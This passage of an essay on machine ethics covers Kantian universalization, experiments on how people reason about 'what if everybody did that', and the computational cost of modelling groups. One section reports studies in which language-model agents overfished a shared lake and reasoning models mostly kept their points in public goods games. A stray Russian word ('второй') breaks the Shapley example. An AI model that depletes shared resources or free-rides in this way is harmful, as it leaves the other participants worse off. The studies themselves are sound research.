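3. Check whether Karli can will that world and also will to act on her maxim in it, without contradiction.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On the *logical* reading, nobody would make or accept promises in a world where everyone acted on Karli's reason, so she couldn't make a false one. This reading has trouble with violence, because killing doesn't depend on any social practice and remains possible however many people do it. On the *teleological* reading, the imagined world conflicts with a purpose that all rational beings are supposed to have. On the *practical* reading, which Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, Karli could still make her promise, but it wouldn't get her any money because Jan wouldn't believe it. Olson and Singh use the practical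 reading.

Olson's proof relies on some rules about rational agents. For example, anyone who acts for a purpose must regard the act as a way of achieving it, and nobody can will something and also will its opposite. The proof also relies on three facts about the world: somebody besides Karli wants money to travel, a promise to repay brings in money only if the person being promised believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

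In the proof's imagined world, the other would-be traveller also makes a false promise. As a result, nobody believes promises to repay, and Karli's promise won't get her the money. But by acting on her maxim, Karli treats the promise as a way to get the money. She therefore wills both that the promise works and that it doesn't, so the maxim is impermissible.

Two of the three facts are about what lenders believe. This is the main place where the test relies on psychology, apart from identifying the maxim. Singh's system similarly has to assume that if everyone tells a particular lie, nobody will believe it. Singh calls this the convention of trust.

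But Olson's last fact is much too strong. Real lenders have met liars and still lend money. Taken literally, it means that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's belief in promises. Karli's own lie to Jan would then produce the contradiction even if nobody else ever lied, so the proof would not need the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. That would be more realistic, but somebody would then have to find out how many broken promises lenders will tolerate.

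In some cases, the verdict also depends on what one person believes about another's beliefs. Suppose a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Critics of Kant argue that his test forbids a protective lie, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing people. Korsgaard replies that the lie would still work. The murderer has to hide his plans, so he assumes you don't know he is a murderer, and he would expect the truth even in a world where everyone lies to murderers. Singh reproduces this argument by computer, but only by adding assumptions about what the murderer believes and what people notice when everyone adopts a maxim.

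### What logic can do alone

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three views of how a machine could apply the categorical imperative. On the simplest view, "mere consistency", the machine deduces from the facts whether a maxim leads to a contradiction. This is much the same formal check as in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, and it finds no contradiction in Karli's maxim until someone supplies the facts about lenders.

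Another view adds common sense through *nonmonotonic* reasoning. Unlike ordinary logic, it allows new information to overturn a conclusion that followed from the earlier premises. A machine could conclude that Jan will believe Karli's promise, then withdraw that conclusion after learning that Karli never repaid her last three friends. This suits promising better than Olson's all-or-nothing premise does, but the designer still has to supply the common sense.

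On the last view, which Powers calls coherency, moral deliberation is like revising one's beliefs. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes it as building a coherent system of maxims. The machine would compare a new maxim with those it already accepts and adjust the set if they conflicted. This might reveal the conflict if a robot promised to protect the old man's privacy and also planned to publish his shopping lists. But a thief's maxims could also be coherent, so coherence can't be enough unless some of the maxims are already good.

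In the 2011 reprint of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers asks only whether such a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that a great many humans may do no better.

### Maxims that are too narrow or too broad

John Doe exploited a weakness in step one by writing his own name into his maxim. Olson blocks this by having the program replace every name with a variable before it runs the test. The agent's name and any names in the purpose become "everyone", and names that appear only in the action become "somebody". This is how Karli's plan to deceive Jan turned into a world where everyone who wants travel money deceives somebody.

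A maxim can single out one person without naming them. "When I am a left-handed tenor who has just moved to Leeds, I will lie to get money" contains no names, but it applies to so few people that lenders would hardly notice if everyone followed it. Olson avoids this problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims, so that they contain only an act and a purpose.

The drawback of that solution is that a maxim made up of an act and a purpose has no separate place for circumstances such as consent. Olson points out that the test permits a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save her life, because cutting would still save lives if all surgeons did it. But it would save lives whether or not the patients were willing. A designer could write consent into the act ("cut into a consenting patient"), but then John Doe could write his left-handedness into the act as well.

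Maxims can also be too broad. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but it isn't wrong to become a dentist. A maxim of saying false things would prohibit jokes along with lies. Singh's system separates the two by purpose, since a lie has to be believed to succeed and a joke doesn't. Olson accepts that the test might permit a murder if the murderer accurately describes it as "destroying a collection of cells". Olson assumes that maxims are properly described before they reach the program, and notes that philosophers, including O'Neill, think describing them probably takes moral judgment. If they are right, a machine can't get all its moral judgment from the test, because it needs some to describe the maxims first.

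One reply, which fits Millgram's account of the Kantian procedure, is that the agent can't choose the description, because the maxim has to be the one they really act on. John Doe wants easy money and would lie just as readily if his name were Richard Roe, so his name isn't part of his maxim. The correct description therefore depends on facts about what he would do in other circumstances, as does the difference between the shopper and the thief. These facts may be easier to establish for a machine than for a person, because its designers can change the name in its instructions and run it again. The reply doesn't help with someone who lies only because of his name, but such people must be rare.

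### Is the test a forecast?

Many Kantians would deny that the test requires the forecast that Allen, Varner and Zinser considered so much harder than predicting the weather.

On the logical reading, Karli's promise fails because of what promising is. Surveying lenders could not change the result, just as surveying chess players could not make it possible to castle without a king. Hooker and Kim (2018) also avoid forecasts in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They derive ethical principles from the formal properties that an agent's reasons must have to be coherent.

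The practical reading requires something closer to a prediction, but a limited one. Karli has to work out only whether her own plan would still succeed under the universal law. That law stipulates what everyone does, so she doesn't have to estimate how many people would copy her. She also doesn't have to judge whether a world without loans would be unpleasant. For the false promise, a rough idea of one typical lender is enough. Another of Olson's examples, a maxim of never helping anyone in order to have more leisure, requires even less. The proof assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help, without referring to anyone's beliefs.

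So these Kantians can reject the comparison with weather forecasting, at least for Kant's own examples. The comparison is harder to reject for the city full of care robots that report every missing banknote. The universal law determines what the robots do, but not how the neighbours react. In this case, the practical reading therefore needs a model of a population and the computing required to run it.

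### How ordinary people universalize

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied what ordinary people mean when they ask "What if everybody did that?" They focused on *threshold problems*, such as overfishing, in which an act does no harm if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. These cases are useful because one extra fisherman harms nobody and may break no rule, so the usual explanations of moral judgment don't predict that he does anything wrong.

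Levine and colleagues deal with the dentist by changing the question slightly. They propose that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few people want to. What matters is therefore the number of interested people, meaning those who would do the act if they thought it was morally all right. If *U*(*n*) is how well things go for everyone when *n* people do it, the probability that somebody will judge the act acceptable is

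P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

with *n* set to the number of interested people. The formula compares a world where nobody feels free to act with one where everybody does. τ measures how strongly the difference affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval.

Suppose that 20 flats share a boiler, and each has a button for an extra-hot bath. An extra-hot bath is worth 1 to the person in it. The boiler can supply seven of these baths in an evening, but an eighth shuts it down and leaves all 20 flats without hot water, for a total value of −20. The care robot is running the old man's bath and has to decide whether to press the button. Let τ be 0.2 and β be 0.

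If only three residents, including the old man, would like an extra-hot bath, then *U*(3) is 3 and the formula gives 0.65. If all 20 would like one, *U*(20) is −20 and the formula gives 0.02, although the robot would press the same button. It still gives 0.02 if the other 19 residents have decided to leave their buttons alone, so that one press would do no harm. Someone who considered only the actual effects would compare *U*(0) with *U*(1) and get 0.55 in both cases.

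The experiments had the same structure. In the main story, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a more powerful hook comes on the market. The fish are safe if fewer than three people use it and certain to die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everyone else would like to use it but has decided not to, out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John has spoken to all of them and knows he will be the only one using it. 76% of people thought it was acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone else was.

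People might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a local norm against the hook. Levine and colleagues therefore wrote two more versions in which all the holidaymakers were interested but personally committed to traditional fishing, so any such norm would have been equally strong in both. In the version where the lake had a limit, 51% found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 93% in the version where the fish would be fine however many people used it.

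This is good evidence that some people universalize, but they seem to be a minority. In a later experiment, Levine and colleagues asked the same people about the lake several times, changing the number of interested fishermen from 0 up to 19. Of these people, 55% always accepted John's hook and 18% always rejected it. Only 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly where the number of interested people passed the lake's limit. Far more people endorse the reasoning when somebody offers it to them. In another study, 77% of responses to threshold problems accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing explanation. (So did 52% of responses to cases like hitting somebody, where it is a rather odd thing to say.)

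Universalizing doesn't seem to require much education. Levine and colleagues told children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was okay if he was the only one who wanted a stone than if others wanted one too. But the effect was small. Of the 180 children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

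Another experiment bears on the practical reading of Kant. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that will increase his profits. It would do the same for the fishermen, but if too many boats use it, the fish will die. John doesn't need fish, so his plan would work just as well if everyone used the oil, and 90% of a separate group of people agreed that it would. On the practical reading, the maxim should pass. Yet approval fell from 71% when the fishermen weren't interested in the oil to 42% when they were. People were considering what would happen to everyone on the lake, not whether John's plan would defeat itself. A machine built on the practical reading would presumably approve of the oil, and most of the people who read the version with interested fishermen would disagree with it. A survey can't show, however, that Kantians are wrong about ethics.

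The lake case also provides some of the clearest support for modelling what others want. Only John uses the hook in either of the main versions, so a machine that counted hooks, like the traffic engineer counting cars, would find no difference between them. The versions differ only in what the other 19 would like to do. John found this out by asking them, which is much easier than inferring it and works as long as they are honest.

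One weakness of the formula is that it compares only two rules: everyone is free to act, or nobody is. With 20 interested residents, a robot following the formula does not press the button, and if all the robots follow it, the boiler heats no extra baths when it could safely heat seven. A rota would be better. It looks like John Doe's maxim because each flat presses the button only on its own evenings, but under a rota everyone gets a turn. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related research, places universalization beside *virtual bargaining*, in which people imagine what they would agree to if they could negotiate. Residents who negotiated would probably agree on a rota.

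### Language models on a shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put language models in a similar position. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses. Starting with a full lake, the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or ten each, indefinitely. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

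Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o, the best of them, succeeded in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Among the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate.

Piatti and colleagues then added to each agent's memory a statement that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This was their version of universalization. In cases where the resource had not already survived the whole year, it lasted four months longer on average, the agents' total gain rose by 29 units, and efficiency rose by 24%.

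Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs for each model and added some newer ones:

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
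| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

With the sentence added, several models that had failed without it survived the full year. It did not help the two Llama-2 models and helped the smallest Qwen model very little. The three strongest models survived the year without it.

It is less clear that the sentence made any of them universalize. The "certain amount" it mentioned was the sustainable threshold, which the simulation had calculated. To find that threshold alone, an agent would have to see that half the fish can be caught each month because the rest will double, divide that half by five, and consider whether the others will take equal shares. Someone who asks "What if everybody did that?" usually has to work out what would happen, but here the sentence supplied the answer.

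GPT-4o's catch suggests that the number mattered. With the sentence added, each GPT-4o agent's catch over the year rose from 71 tons to 116, just short of the maximum of 120. If the sentence had worked as a moral restraint, a model that was already fishing sustainably should have taken the same amount or less. GPT-4o had been too cautious, and it learned from the sentence how much it could safely take. A better test of universalization would ask each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was planning to, and let it work out the answer.

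Piatti and colleagues tested the arithmetic separately. In one set of problems, a model had to calculate the sustainable threshold after being told that everyone would harvest equally. In another, it had to form its own belief about what the others would do. Accuracy on the first set explained 76% of the variation between models in survival time, and accuracy on the second explained 82%. These results fit the idea that modelling others helps, but they may mostly show that more capable models do better on every task, since accuracy on a test of choosing a sustainable amount without any group interaction explained 92%.

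Curvo and colleagues also ran mixed groups without the added sentence, and at least one model seems to have worked out the limit on its own. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent told a GPT-4o-mini agent that they would deplete the lake if they all increased their catches, and suggested ten tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent, which had just caught 20 tons, agreed to stick to ten if everyone else did. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always lasted the year. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted the year in only one run out of three. With three, the lake collapsed in the first month, because the agents fish before they can talk.

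Changing the story helped some models as much as adding the universalization sentence did. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to clear away, but kept the mathematics the same. Nearly all the models, including both Llama-2 models, then kept the house habitable for the full year or close to it without the universalization sentence. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishing story. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned in training that people share household chores.

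### When more reasoning means less giving

Two studies from 2025 found that models with better reasoning mostly cooperated less in *public goods games*, where players choose how much of their own money to put into a common fund. We would expect the opposite if models fail on the lake because they can't foresee the consequences.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a four-player game that doubles whatever the players contribute and divides it equally among them. If each player starts with 100 points, they all finish with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. But a player who keeps the 100 while the other three contribute finishes with 250. Each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do, but this leaves the group worse off.

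In a single round, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, but its reasoning version contributed in only 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, contributing in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps reduced its contribution rate from 96% to 33%. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740.

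The extra steps weren't neutral, though. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and one sequence began by clarifying the objective and ended by considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. A sequence that ended by asking what would happen if everyone kept their money might have produced a different result, since each player gets 200 points if everyone contributes and only 100 if no one does.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds and could choose to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens a round, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 on average and o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. People in the original version of the experiment contributed 18.3. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when set to reason more, which doesn't fit the paper's title. It contributed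 9.3 tokens at the lowest level of reasoning, 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest, although the results varied widely at the highest level. The amount of reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain why reasoning models keep their tokens.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would play. But the two kinds of game test different things. DeepSeek-V3 never overfished in the reproduction of GovSim, but in Li and Shirado's public goods game it contributed in only 23 trials out of 100, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, never contributed. Even a selfish agent has a reason to limit its catch on the lake, because it will want fish next month, but it has no such reason to contribute in a single round of the public goods game. So even if a model avoids overfishing by working out what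 would happen if everyone overfished, it may do so only to protect its own supply of fish.

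## How the computation grows with the number of agents

How much computation a machine needs to model a population depends on what it tries to work out about the people in it. Adding up the wishes of eight billion people is easy if the machine already knows what they want, whereas finding the best plan for just two robots that can't communicate with each other may be practically impossible.

### How fast a problem grows

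Stenseke explains the difference with a salad bar. Somebody who judges each ingredient separately, and takes all the good ones, makes 30 decisions for 30 ingredients. But ingredients that are good separately may be awful together, like sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Finding the best salad can then mean considering every combination, and 30 ingredients make more than a billion. At one a second, this takes about 34 years. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take 37 years. (Stenseke's paper has 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

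Computer scientists describe this growth by comparing the number of steps with the size of the problem, *n*. If the number of steps grows like *n*, *n*² or *n*³, the growth is *polynomial* and the problem is tractable. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the growth is *exponential*, and adding one to *n* doubles the number of steps. The notation O(*n*²) means that, for large *n*, the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of *n*².

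They also sort yes-or-no problems into classes. Four of them matter here:

| Class | What a computer can do with the problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | Solve them in a polynomial number of steps |
| NP | Check a "yes" in a polynomial number of steps, given the right evidence |
| PSPACE | Solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | Check a "yes" in an exponential number of steps, given evidence that may itself be exponentially long |

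Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. They have proved that some problems in NEXP are not in P, so an NEXP-complete problem is certainly intractable.

### Counting everybody's preferences

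The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. In the simplest version that Stenseke analyses, an agent checks each action against its own preferences, as if somebody else were doing it to the agent. With *n* actions and *p* preferences, this takes O(*np*) steps, or about ten steps for two actions and five preferences. This method can fail because people want different things. For example, a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there, an objection that goes back to Kant.

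A better version checks each action against the preferences of everyone else. With *o* other people, it takes O(*npo*) steps. If there are two actions and each person has five preferences, each extra person adds ten steps. For 8 billion people, Stenseke gets 80 billion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in 80 seconds.

But the formula assumes that the machine already knows how each action would affect each preference. A robot that spent one minute questioning each of the world's 8 billion people would need about 15,000 years. Even in the old man's building, a care robot deciding whether to vacuum at night could do the 190 steps for his 19 neighbours almost instantly, but it would first have to find out who sleeps lightly.

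Stenseke also considers a version in which the agent applies the Golden Rule to its behaviour in general. The agent must then work out how it would like others to take its preferences into account, which might involve respect or fairness as well as particular wishes. Stenseke gives no formula for this version, because doing so would require a computational specification of an adult human being.

### Combining everybody's choices

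These sums consider one agent's action while everybody else stays still. If other people are choosing too, the result may depend on the combination of their choices. With *k* options for each of *N* agents, the number of combinations is *k*ᴺ. The table compares this with the Golden Rule sum, for two options each and a computer that checks a billion combinations a second:

| Agents | Golden Rule steps (2 actions, 5 preferences) | Combinations of choices | Time to check every combination |
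|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | A millionth of a second |
| 20 | 200 | About 1 million | A thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 400 | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1,000 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster computers help very little. Doubling the speed allows the machine to consider one more agent in the same time.

The computation grows faster with the number of agents when each agent has more options. Winfield's robot tested about 30 moves of its own every half second, while the two stand-ins followed a fixed program. If each stand-in had also been free to choose among 30 moves, the robot would have had 27,000 combinations to simulate.

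The combinations matter only when the choices interact. If every flat in the old man's building had its own heater, the robot could work out the effect of each bath separately and add up the results. With a shared boiler it can't, because an eighth extra-hot bath cancels the value of the other seven. Even a single agent faces this growth if it plans several actions that affect one another. Stenseke calculates that four possible actions make 15 plans if their order doesn't matter and 64 if it does.

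### Beliefs about beliefs

So far, the machine has only had to list what people might do. To predict what they will do, it must also estimate their beliefs, including their beliefs about the machine.

The usual mathematical description of planning under uncertainty is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, what the agent can observe, and the rewards. Because the agent can't see the state directly, it keeps a probability for each state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

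In an *interactive* POMDP, the state includes models of the other agents, so an agent is uncertain about what the others believe and want as well as where things are. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), which set out the method, illustrates it with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other door, and loses 1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If any agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side.

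The two-player version of the game adds a player whose doors creak when they open. A simple planner could treat this player as noise and assume that they open each door 10% of the time and otherwise listen. An interactive planner works out what the second player has probably heard, and so what they will probably do. At one point in a three-round game, it puts the probability that they will listen at 97% instead of 80%. With one round left, the interactive planner does no better than the simple one, because there is no time to use the better prediction. With two rounds left it does better, but only because it accounts for the other player also behaving differently as the end approaches. Tracking the other player's beliefs starts to help when three rounds are left.

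At level 0, an agent treats everyone else as noise. At level 1, it considers several possible level-0 agents, at level 2 several possible level-1 agents, and so on. If it considers *M* models at each of *l* nested levels, it has to solve O(*M*ˡ) ordinary POMDPs. For example, the care robot might consider four models of the neighbour, as a shopper, a thief, a borrower or someone who is muddled. In each case she might have four models of the robot, and each of those might include four models of her. With four models at each of four levels, the robot has to solve 256 POMDPs, and a fifth level raises the number to 1,024. Each POMDP is PSPACE-complete even if the planning stops after a fixed number of rounds.

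That formula is for one other agent. With more, the planner has to consider every combination of models. If ten neighbours could each be any of the four types, there are about a million combinations, not counting what each neighbour might think of the others. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced the computation needed to represent nested beliefs by sampling them. A second method, which samples likely observations, substantially reduced the computation needed to search through possible plans but didn't eliminate it.

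An agent that reasons about nested beliefs only up to level 4 may fail to predict one that reasons up to level 5. Removing the limit wouldn't solve this, because no program can fully compute infinitely nested beliefs. A perfect modeller would also have to model agents that were modelling it. This creates a problem of self-reference much like the one behind Turing's proof that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

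### Two robots that can't talk

Agents who share a goal may also have trouble planning together if they see different things. Suppose two care robots work in separate rooms and cannot communicate. In each round, a robot takes one of two actions and then hears one of two sounds. A plan for three rounds must specify an action for seven situations: one at the start, two after the first sound and four after the second. Each robot therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, and together they have 16,384 pairs of plans. With five rounds, there are 31 situations, about 2.1 billion plans for each robot and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations.

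A robot acting alone has as many plans to choose from as each robot in a pair, but it can summarise everything it has heard as a probability for each state of the world. That summary isn't enough for a robot in a pair, because its best action also depends on what the other robot will do, which depends on sounds that only the other has heard.

Planning for one agent over a limited number of rounds is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that planning for two or more agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete, a result that dates from at least a decade earlier. The worst cases with two or more agents probably take doubly exponential time, the same rate at which the number of plans grew for the two robots.

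The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent is given the position of a random square on an enormous grid and names a tile to put there, without knowing which square the other has. They fail if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. To be sure of succeeding, they must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid, even though they will name only two tiles.

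In this problem, the big increase in difficulty comes with the second agent, and the complexity class stays the same for any larger fixed number. The argument for modelling other minds, however, relies heavily on how many agents there are.

### Finding the best joint arrangement

A machine might try to avoid all this by looking for an arrangement that everyone would keep to. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Whiff and Poof are in one equilibrium if they both push their buttons, and in another if neither does. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, as long as players can choose at random.

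An equilibrium can be hard to find even when we know it exists. Stenseke compares this to unfolding a map of the region you are standing in. Some point on the map must lie exactly over the place it represents, but you still have to look for it. If two players' interests are directly opposed, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. For games in general, even with two players, the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but may have no fast method of finding one.

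One direct method for two players is to guess which options each player ever uses, then solve equations to check the guess. With *k* options each, there are (2ᵏ − 1)² possible guesses, which is about a million for 10 options and about 1.1 trillion for 20.

A moral machine would also aim for a good equilibrium, since settling for just any equilibrium might leave Whiff and Poof with 6 units when they could have had 10. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Stenseke reports Conitzer and Sandholm's result that even getting close to the highest total is intractable.

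For large groups, the computation is harder than these results suggest. Computer scientists count steps relative to the size of the problem's description, and a table listing every outcome for 40 players with two options each has 1.1 trillion entries. A method that takes polynomial time in the size of the table therefore still takes exponential time in the number of players.

In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player receives a signal, and nobody gains by ignoring it if the others obey theirs. For example, a driver at a red light does best to wait because the cross traffic has a green one. Computers can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, even for many games with lots of players and a short description. But for nearly all these kinds of game, finding the one that is best for everyone is again NP-hard.

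A machine that found the best arrangement would still need other people to play their parts. Stenseke points out that it would have to persuade them, force them, or hope they had done the same calculation. Whiff can work out in seconds that both players should push, but he still won't know what Poof will do.

More computing power can also make cooperation harder. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, perfectly rational players defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

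### Dividing blame within a group

Groups also make it harder to judge what people have already done. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) imagines 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all do it, and the fish die. The formula for Grace and the white powder gives each fisherman a blame score near zero, because none of them thought that his own restraint would change anything. Their beliefs weren't unreasonable either, since they turned out to be right.

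Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start by scoring the group's blame. They estimate how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, then reduce the score according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines would get a higher score than fishermen with no common language.

They then divide the group's score among its members with the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. A person's share is the amount they add to the score when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

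Suppose the old man has fallen in the bath and lifting him takes two people. Ann has the only key to his flat, Ben and Cal live next door, and none of them comes. A group scores 1 if it could have lifted him and 0 if it couldn't, ignoring the burden of helping. Ann and one other person are enough, but Ben and Cal can't get in without her. The three can join the group in six orders. Ann raises the score from 0 to 1 in the four orders where she isn't first. In the other two, the второй person to join raises it, which is Ben in one order and Cal in the other. Ann therefore gets two thirds of the blame, and Ben and Cal get a sixth each.

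In general, for a group of *N* people, person *j*'s share is

Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (*N* − |S|)! / *N*!] × (score of S − score of S without *j*)

where S stands in turn for every subgroup that includes *j*, and |S| is its size. There are 2^(*N* − 1) such subgroups. That makes 4 for the neighbours, 64 for a committee of seven, about 550 billion for 40 people and about 6 × 10²⁹ for the fishermen.

Friedenberg and Halpern work through the committee example. Everyone wants a bill that needs four votes to pass, but members may gain by voting no if it passes anyway. Five members vote no. One of the five thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She thought members could raise these chances by putting pressure on one another, at a cost of 100 each, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Her share of the blame is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would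 have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets a share of 0.022, presumably because she could have done more to persuade the rest.

A designer could replace the Shapley value with a formula that needs less computation, but would lose at least one of three properties that only the Shapley value combines. The shares add up to exactly the group's total blame, they don't depend on people's names, and nobody gets a smaller share for contributing more to every subgroup's score. The philosopher David Cooper would probably have dropped the first property, since he compared some collective blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination and doesn't divide into an amount for each ingredient.

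The number of subgroups also doesn't account for the work of scoring each one. To score the fishermen properly, a machine would have to know whether any 30 of them could have lobbied for a new law or paid for sensors on the boats. Friedenberg and Halpern think a full model of such possibilities may not be feasible, so they let the user assign a cost directly to each result a group could have brought about.

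### What the worst case proves

Nearly all the hardness results above are about the *worst case*. They rule out a method that is fast on every problem of a given kind, but a method could still be fast on most of them, or on all the ones a care robot will ever meet.

Real problems often have a structure that lets the robot avoid most of the computation. The 20 flats with a shared boiler have over a million combinations of baths, but only the number of baths matters, so the robot needs to consider just 21 cases. If the 100 fishermen are all alike, each gets a hundredth of the group's blame, and there is no need to add up 6 × 10²⁹ terms. Problems are hard when people differ in ways that matter and the effect of each choice depends on the others. Some moral problems are like this, such as deciding how 40 relatives with different jobs, cars and grudges should share the care of one old man.

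The results also depend on how one formalises a moral theory as a computational problem. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found consequentialism and deontology equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, contrast this with a later analysis by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in which some forms of deontology took linear time and utilitarianism was PSPACE-complete. Reynolds analysed the evaluation of actions, while Lindner and colleagues analysed whole plans. Neither result establishes how much computation consequentialism requires in general.

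Assuming that P and NP are different, Stenseke concludes that machines can't be morally perfect, in the sense of always finding the best answer. People don't meet that standard either. Stenseke also accepts that the analysis may have limited relevance to real systems. Neural networks often do well at tasks whose general versions are intractable, and theorists can't fully explain why. Stenseke and Balkenius point out that, with good sensors and enough training, the ethical part of a self-driving car's computing might be trivial.

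Given these results, no designer can guarantee that a machine will quickly find the best joint plan for every group, and more training or faster chips won't change that. Accepting a nearly optimal plan doesn't always help, because some of these problems are also hard to approximate in the worst case.

### People and the weather

Allen, Varner and Zinser thought that predicting a maxim's effects on a population would be far harder than forecasting the weather. The number of people can't be the main reason, because a weather model tracks many millions of numbers, more than there are people in most cities. The weather is also chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless.

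Weather forecasts have nevertheless improved a great deal since 2000. Some weather services now use neural networks that have learned from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes. Learning from old records works because the air follows the same physics whatever the forecasters announce. Traffic is harder to predict this way, because drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic in Leeds may well go to York instead. The city of care robots has the same difficulty, because the neighbours react to the robots.

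Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games this difficulty has no solution. In their example, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. A wins a small treat if the pennies match, and B wins one if they don't. The treat, such as ice cream or crisps, depends on how the pennies are turned, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

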